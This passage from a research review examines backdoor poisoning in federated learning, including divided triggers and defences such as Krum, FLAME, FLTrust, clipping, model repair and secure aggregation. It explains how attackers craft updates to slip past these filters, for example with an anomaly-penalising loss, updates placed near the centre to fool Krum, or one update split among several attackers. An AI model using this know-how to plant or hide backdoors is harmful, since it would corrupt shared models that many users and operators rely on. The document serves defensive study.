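If the combined update has length 3 in the backdoor direction and length 4 at right angles to it, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then declined. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the model having learned the backdoor. After that, poisoned samples change the model little, and the updates of affected participants resemble those of the others. A server that starts checking updates late in training may therefore find little difference between the two groups even though the backdoor works.

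The ratio was highest when about half of the participants were affected. Above that share, the backdoor does not weaken, but the average of the few remaining unaffected participants becomes an unreliable reference. Calculating the ratio requires knowing which participants are affected, so it helps to explain the attack, but a server cannot use it to detect the attack.

### Defences when most participants are affected

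Zhao and colleagues tried three defences. Krum keeps updates that lie close to many others, FreqFed checks updates for unusual frequency patterns, and FoundationFL adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule such as the median. When fewer than half of the participants were affected, Krum and FreqFed held the attack's success rate close to 0% but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. With FoundationFL, the success rate rose as more participants were affected. All three defences failed once most participants were affected.

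The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" is therefore too broad. Krum and FreqFed look for updates that differ from the majority, and they worked while the majority was clean. Their failure once most updates were poisoned is still a serious weakness, because six of ten organisations might well download the same poisoned dataset, even though an attacker would find it hard to take over that many.

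Other recent work on federated language models includes *ProtegoFed* (2026), a defence against poisoned data scattered among participants, and *FedGraph* (2026), which considers attackers who control participants and can manipulate both their data and their updates. Lian and colleagues list triggers split into pieces of text as an open problem. For instance, attackers could each train on one word of a phrase, but it is unknown whether this would work better than if they all trained on the whole phrase.

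## What a federated server can filter out

In each round of federated learning, the server normally receives one update from each selected participant, listing how local training changed every weight in the model. Malicious updates often differ from honest ones in direction or size, so the server can look for them by comparing the updates before combining them. Xie and colleagues presented the divided trigger partly as a way to make malicious updates harder to spot.

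### Four ways to treat the updates

Suppose a model has two weights and a training round has five participants. Four honest participants send the updates (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and an attacker sends (−6, 8).

Krum scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours. If $n$ updates arrive and the server expects at most $f$ malicious ones, the score of update $u_i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|u_i - u_j\|$$

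where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, these are the two closest. Each honest update is at a distance of 1 from two others, so it scores 2. The attacker's nearest neighbours are 9.2 and 9.9 away, which gives a score of 19.1. Krum uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, and if it keeps four here, it drops the attacker's.

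Clipping with noise rejects nothing but limits the length of each update to a bound $S$:

$$u \leftarrow u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The attacker's update has a length of 10, so a bound of 5 halves it to (−3, 4). The honest updates are all shorter than 3, so they are unchanged. After averaging, the server adds a small random number to each weight to weaken whatever remains of the backdoor.

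FLAME groups similar updates into clusters, discards those outside the main cluster, clips the rest and adds noise. Discarding and clipping updates limits the attacker's influence, so FLAME can add less noise.

In FLTrust, the server trains on a small set of trusted data and compares every client's update with its own. Updates that point in a similar direction get a high weight, and those that point the opposite way get zero weight. The server also rescales all of them to the same length as its own update. If the server's update is (1, 1), the honest updates get weights of 0.95 or 1 and the attacker's gets 0.14.

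| Rule | Combined update |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Plain average of all five | (0, 2.8) |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Clipping to length 5, before noise | (0.6, 2.0) |
| FLTrust | (0.91, 0.98) |

FLTrust's result is shorter because the server's own update is short, but its direction is almost right.

### The divided trigger against these defences

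Lian and colleagues ran all four defences against the groups of attackers from their main experiment, with the server selecting participants at random. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack:

| Defence | Success, full trigger | Success, one piece each | Success, two pieces each | Malicious updates accepted (full trigger, one piece each) | Clean accuracy (full trigger) |
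|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% | all | 85.7% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 70.6% | all | 86.6% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 17.8% | 21.8%, 16.6% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 63.5%, 58.2% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.2%, 3.6% | 84.5% |

Dividing the trigger did not help malicious updates get past the filters. The defences accepted fewer updates from attackers who each used one piece than from attackers who each used the whole trigger, and the divided trigger succeeded less often under every defence.

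The number of accepted updates may explain part of the gap. The four attackers together sent about 80 updates. When they used the full trigger, Multi-Krum accepted about four, each of which trained the model on the whole pattern. When they split the trigger into pieces, it accepted about three, an average of less than one per piece.

FLTrust kept attack success rates low even though it accepted more than half of the malicious updates. An update counts as accepted even if its weight is close to zero, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how well the defence works.

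On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLAME accepted slightly more updates from the divided trigger than from the full one (23.1% versus 19.6% on MNIST), but neither attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The small convolutional networks used in these tests often fail to learn the pieces of the trigger even without a defence, so CIFAR-10 is the fairer test.

The conditions favoured Multi-Krum. The server discarded two of the ten updates in each round, and with four attackers among 100 participants, it would select more than two attackers in only about one round in 360. In about two thirds of rounds, it would select no attackers and discard two honest updates.

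The results also depend on implementation details. Lian and colleagues at first passed the running statistics of ResNet-18's normalisation layers through the defences along with the weights. After they corrected this, the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%.

Xie and colleagues based their claim on two other defences, RFA and FoolsGold, and on a comparison with a single attacker. Dao and colleagues tested the same two defences with 10% of participants malicious in both attacks. On CIFAR-10, both defences failed against the full trigger, but dividing it did not help the attackers. Under RFA, the full trigger succeeded 81.0% of the time and the divided one 61.6%. Under FoolsGold, the rates were 86.5% and 22.6%.

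The two studies differ on how well FLAME works. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, it detected only 11.5% of the malicious updates that used the full trigger, and that trigger succeeded 84.2% of the time. It detected 35.6% of the updates that used pieces of the trigger. It also discarded 39.3% of updates in rounds with no attacker. Dao and colleagues note that FLAME is sensitive to its clustering settings, and they used more attackers than the other study did, so neither set of results shows how well FLAME would work in general.

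All of this evidence concerns trigger pieces placed close together. For that layout, the claim that dividing the trigger evades filters has no support when the divided and undivided attacks use the same number of attackers. Lian and colleagues did not test the filters with the pieces in the corners of the image, the layout in which dividing the trigger made the attack stronger.

### What clipping can stop

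Clipping with noise did little in these tests because the attackers sent updates of normal size. More noise would have helped, but it also lowers clean accuracy. The level Lian and colleagues chose lowered it by 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and ten times as much noise lowered it by 16.1 points.

Clipping works much better against enlarged updates. Dao and colleagues found that when attackers sent enlarged updates with the full trigger in a single round, clipping reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0%. The same attack succeeded 75.8% of the time against Krum, which had held repeated attacks to 5.1%. They attribute Krum's failure to the enlarged updates being close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

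Suppose, for example, that three attackers all send (−6, 8) alongside the four honest participants, and the server allows for three attackers. Krum then compares each update with its 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, these two neighbours are identical copies, so it scores 0, better than any honest update.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping against attackers who know the bound and send updates as large as it allows. The attackers wanted a digit classifier to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, using the writers' handwriting in place of an added trigger. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected normal accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own but worked better when combined with added noise.

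With 30 participants per round, averaging shrinks an update of length 3 to about 0.1. The attacker must therefore fit the backdoor into a very small change to the model.

Other tests found more modest effects. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, clipping reduced the success rate to about 43%, and clipping with noise reduced it to about 35%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested clipping with noise on Reddit comments, with 1,000 participants per round. Their attack still worked for some sentences when 50 participants were malicious. Settings strict enough to stop it made the model much worse at its normal task.

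### Updates designed to pass a filter

An attacker who knows the filter can train against it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose the loss

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

The first term rewards accuracy on both clean and backdoored inputs. The second penalises whatever the server treats as unusual, such as a large distance from the current model, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. An update can satisfy both terms because honest updates vary so much. People type different things and photograph different objects, so a server that rejected every unusual update would lose much of what the model is meant to learn.

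An attacker can get past Krum by submitting updates close to the current model. In a test with 1,000 participants in one round, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were widely scattered, while the attackers' updates were clustered near the centre. Krum then selected a malicious update with high probability, even when attackers made up a tiny share of the participants. The attacker did not have to enlarge that update, because Krum does not average it with the others.

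Several attackers can also divide the update instead of the trigger. If four attackers each send (−1.5, 2), their updates add up to the same (−6, 8). Each has a length of 2.5, shorter than the honest update (2, 2), so any length bound that accepts the honest update would accept these too. Lian and colleagues describe published attacks that similarly shrink or rotate individual updates while controlling their sum, but they did not run these attacks. One of the studies they review placed four attackers among the ten participants of every round, which random selection would rarely do.

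A better trigger can also let an attack succeed despite the filters. Dao and colleagues tested A3FL and IBA, which compute their triggers from the current shared model. Multi-Krum detected more than 80% of the malicious updates from both attacks on CIFAR-10, but A3FL still succeeded 60.5% of the time and IBA 100%. IBA's trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of images before any poisoning began. To that extent, the trigger is an adversarial example that works on many images, and filtering updates could not remove its effect.

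### Repairing the combined model

A server can also examine the model after combining the updates. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted images and tried three repairs on CIFAR-10 models. Two of them, fine-pruning and further training on clean images, lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points and had almost no effect on the backdoors.

The third repair reconstructed a trigger with Neural Cleanse, then retrained the model on correctly labelled images containing that trigger. The table shows the attack's success rate with all the trigger pieces present, before and after this repair.

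| Network and layout | Attackers used the full trigger | Attackers used one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% |
| VGG-11, compact | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% |

The divided backdoor was easier to remove than the full-trigger backdoor in the compact layout but much harder to remove in the corner layout, where it ended 13.0 to 47.7 points ahead in each of the five repetitions. It had started only 7.1 points ahead on average, so its greater initial strength does not explain the difference.

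In every model, the repair avoided removing the full trigger while leaving a single piece working, which was possible because models trained on pieces respond to them individually. In the corner layout, the best single piece fell to 11.2% while all four together kept 58.4%. The repaired backdoor was therefore closer to the one Xie and colleagues had described, which needs several pieces of its trigger.

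In all 30 models, the reconstructed trigger sent at least 99% of images to the target class, but unlearning it did not remove the attackers' own trigger. Lian and colleagues do not know why corner pieces resist the repair. They tried only one configuration of each method, and a server with more trusted images might do better.

Dividing the trigger can therefore help a backdoor survive a defence, but the evidence comes from cases where the trigger's pieces were widely spaced and the defence repaired the finished model rather than filtering the updates.

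### Secure aggregation

Filtering individual updates conflicts with privacy, a main reason for using federated learning. A server that reads a participant's update can learn about the data behind it. Secure aggregation prevents this with a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of all updates.

One way to do this is for each pair of participants to agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. If two participants have the values 2 and 3 and agree on 50, the server receives 52 and −47. The server can't recover the original value from either number alone, but the two add up to 5, the correct sum.

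With secure aggregation, the server in the first example would learn only that the five updates add up to (0, 14). It could not see that one of them was (−6, 8). Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all need the individual updates, so none of them works in its ordinary form.

The server could ask participants to clip their own updates, but an attacker would ignore the request. Sun and colleagues point to range proofs, which let a participant prove that a number lies within certain limits without revealing it. A server could then enforce a bound on updates it cannot read. In 2019, researchers were still looking for a way to do this without too much computation and communication.

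Some defences need only the sum of the clients' updates. The server can still add noise to that sum and repair the combined model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that secure aggregation rules out the geometric median, but RFA computes it from averages alone, so RFA works even when the server can't see individual updates.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues report in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that deployed systems used none of these filters at the time. They say operators used only plain averaging because it is so efficient, and give as examples Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's speech assistant Siri and credit-risk models at WeBank, a Chinese bank. Plain averaging is compatible with secure aggregation but filters out nothing. The researchers expect operators to rely on keeping attackers out, for example by checking that devices and accounts are genuine, and recommend limiting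 how much data each participant can contribute.

### How many attackers are realistic

Whether plain averaging is good enough depends on how many participants an attacker can control and how often the server selects them. Studies make very different assumptions about both:

| Study | Malicious share of participants | Attackers selected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, repeated poisoning of images | 4% | four in every round |
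| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, word prediction | 0.01% | one in 100 rounds |
| Sun and colleagues | 3.3% or 0.33% | one per round or one in ten rounds |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, poisoned data | at most 0.1% | at most one in 20 rounds |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, manipulated updates | at most 0.01% | at most one in 200 rounds |
| Dao and colleagues | 10% | one per round |
| Lian and colleagues | 4% | two in five rounds |

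The figures for Shejwalkar and colleagues assume 50 participants per round, the most they used for systems made up of many devices.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that very few attackers are enough to plant a backdoor. In their word-prediction task, an attacker who controlled 8 of 80,000 participants and sent enlarged updates achieved a 50% success rate, averaged over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed far more participants for a similar effect, although the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5%, or 2,000, in another.

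The figure of eight needs some caution. The server selected 100 participants per round, so it would select one of the eight about once in 100 rounds on average, and in 37% of 100-round runs it would select none of them. Even a perfect backdoor that never faded would be active in only about 37% of the rounds on average, so the reported 50% seems to require a lucky selection. The experiment is still important because a single enlarged update, sent at the right time, may be enough.

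Sun and colleagues reply that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the share of participants who are attackers. They used handwriting from 3,383 people and let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack, which counteract the backdoor. The attack weakened when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious. The smaller share they tested, 0.33%, is still 33 times the share in the word-prediction experiment, so the two studies did not test the same range. The tasks also differ, because a rare sentence used as a trigger in word prediction hardly occurs in honest participants' data, so their training does little to overwrite the backdoor.

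Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on cost. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker controlling 25% of participants, as some studies assume, would need 250 million phones. To manipulate updates, the attacker must break into or buy each device, at about $25 apiece. At that price, even 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost about $2.5 million, not counting pay for anyone hired to run them.

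They conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice, but they tested attacks that make a model worse on all inputs. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so their measurements would not detect it. Their results for plain averaging are also less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. When 0.01% of participants sent manipulated updates, accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. Elsewhere, they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a deployed system.

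These limits apply to systems with thousands to billions of devices. When a few banks or hospitals train a model together, one malicious organisation among 25 is already 4% of the participants, and the server selects everyone in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely there because the organisations are bound by contract and their software is professionally maintained. Experiments on models cannot test that judgement, because it concerns people and institutions.

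Dao and colleagues object to a different assumption, that attackers take part together. They call DBA ineffective in realistic scenarios because it did worse than the full trigger when participants were selected at random. On CIFAR-10, the full trigger's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack, while the divided trigger never reached 50%. When they let the attackers take part together, as Xie and colleagues had done, DBA became stronger and lasted longer. Dao and colleagues select participants realistically, but 10% of their participants are malicious, which is 100 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

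Dividing the trigger weakens the attack more when there are fewer attackers. Suppose eight attackers among 80,000 participants divided a trigger into four pieces, with two attackers holding each piece. The server would select one of the eight about once in 100 rounds, so it would take about 830 rounds on average for every piece to reach the model. The first piece would probably have faded by then. If all eight used the full trigger instead, the first one selected could plant the whole backdoor, after about 100 rounds on average.

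An attacker with so few participants therefore has good reason to scale up the update and use the whole trigger rather than split it among them. A server that sees individual updates can stop most of that attack by clipping them to a maximum size. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server first needs an efficient way to enforce that limit.
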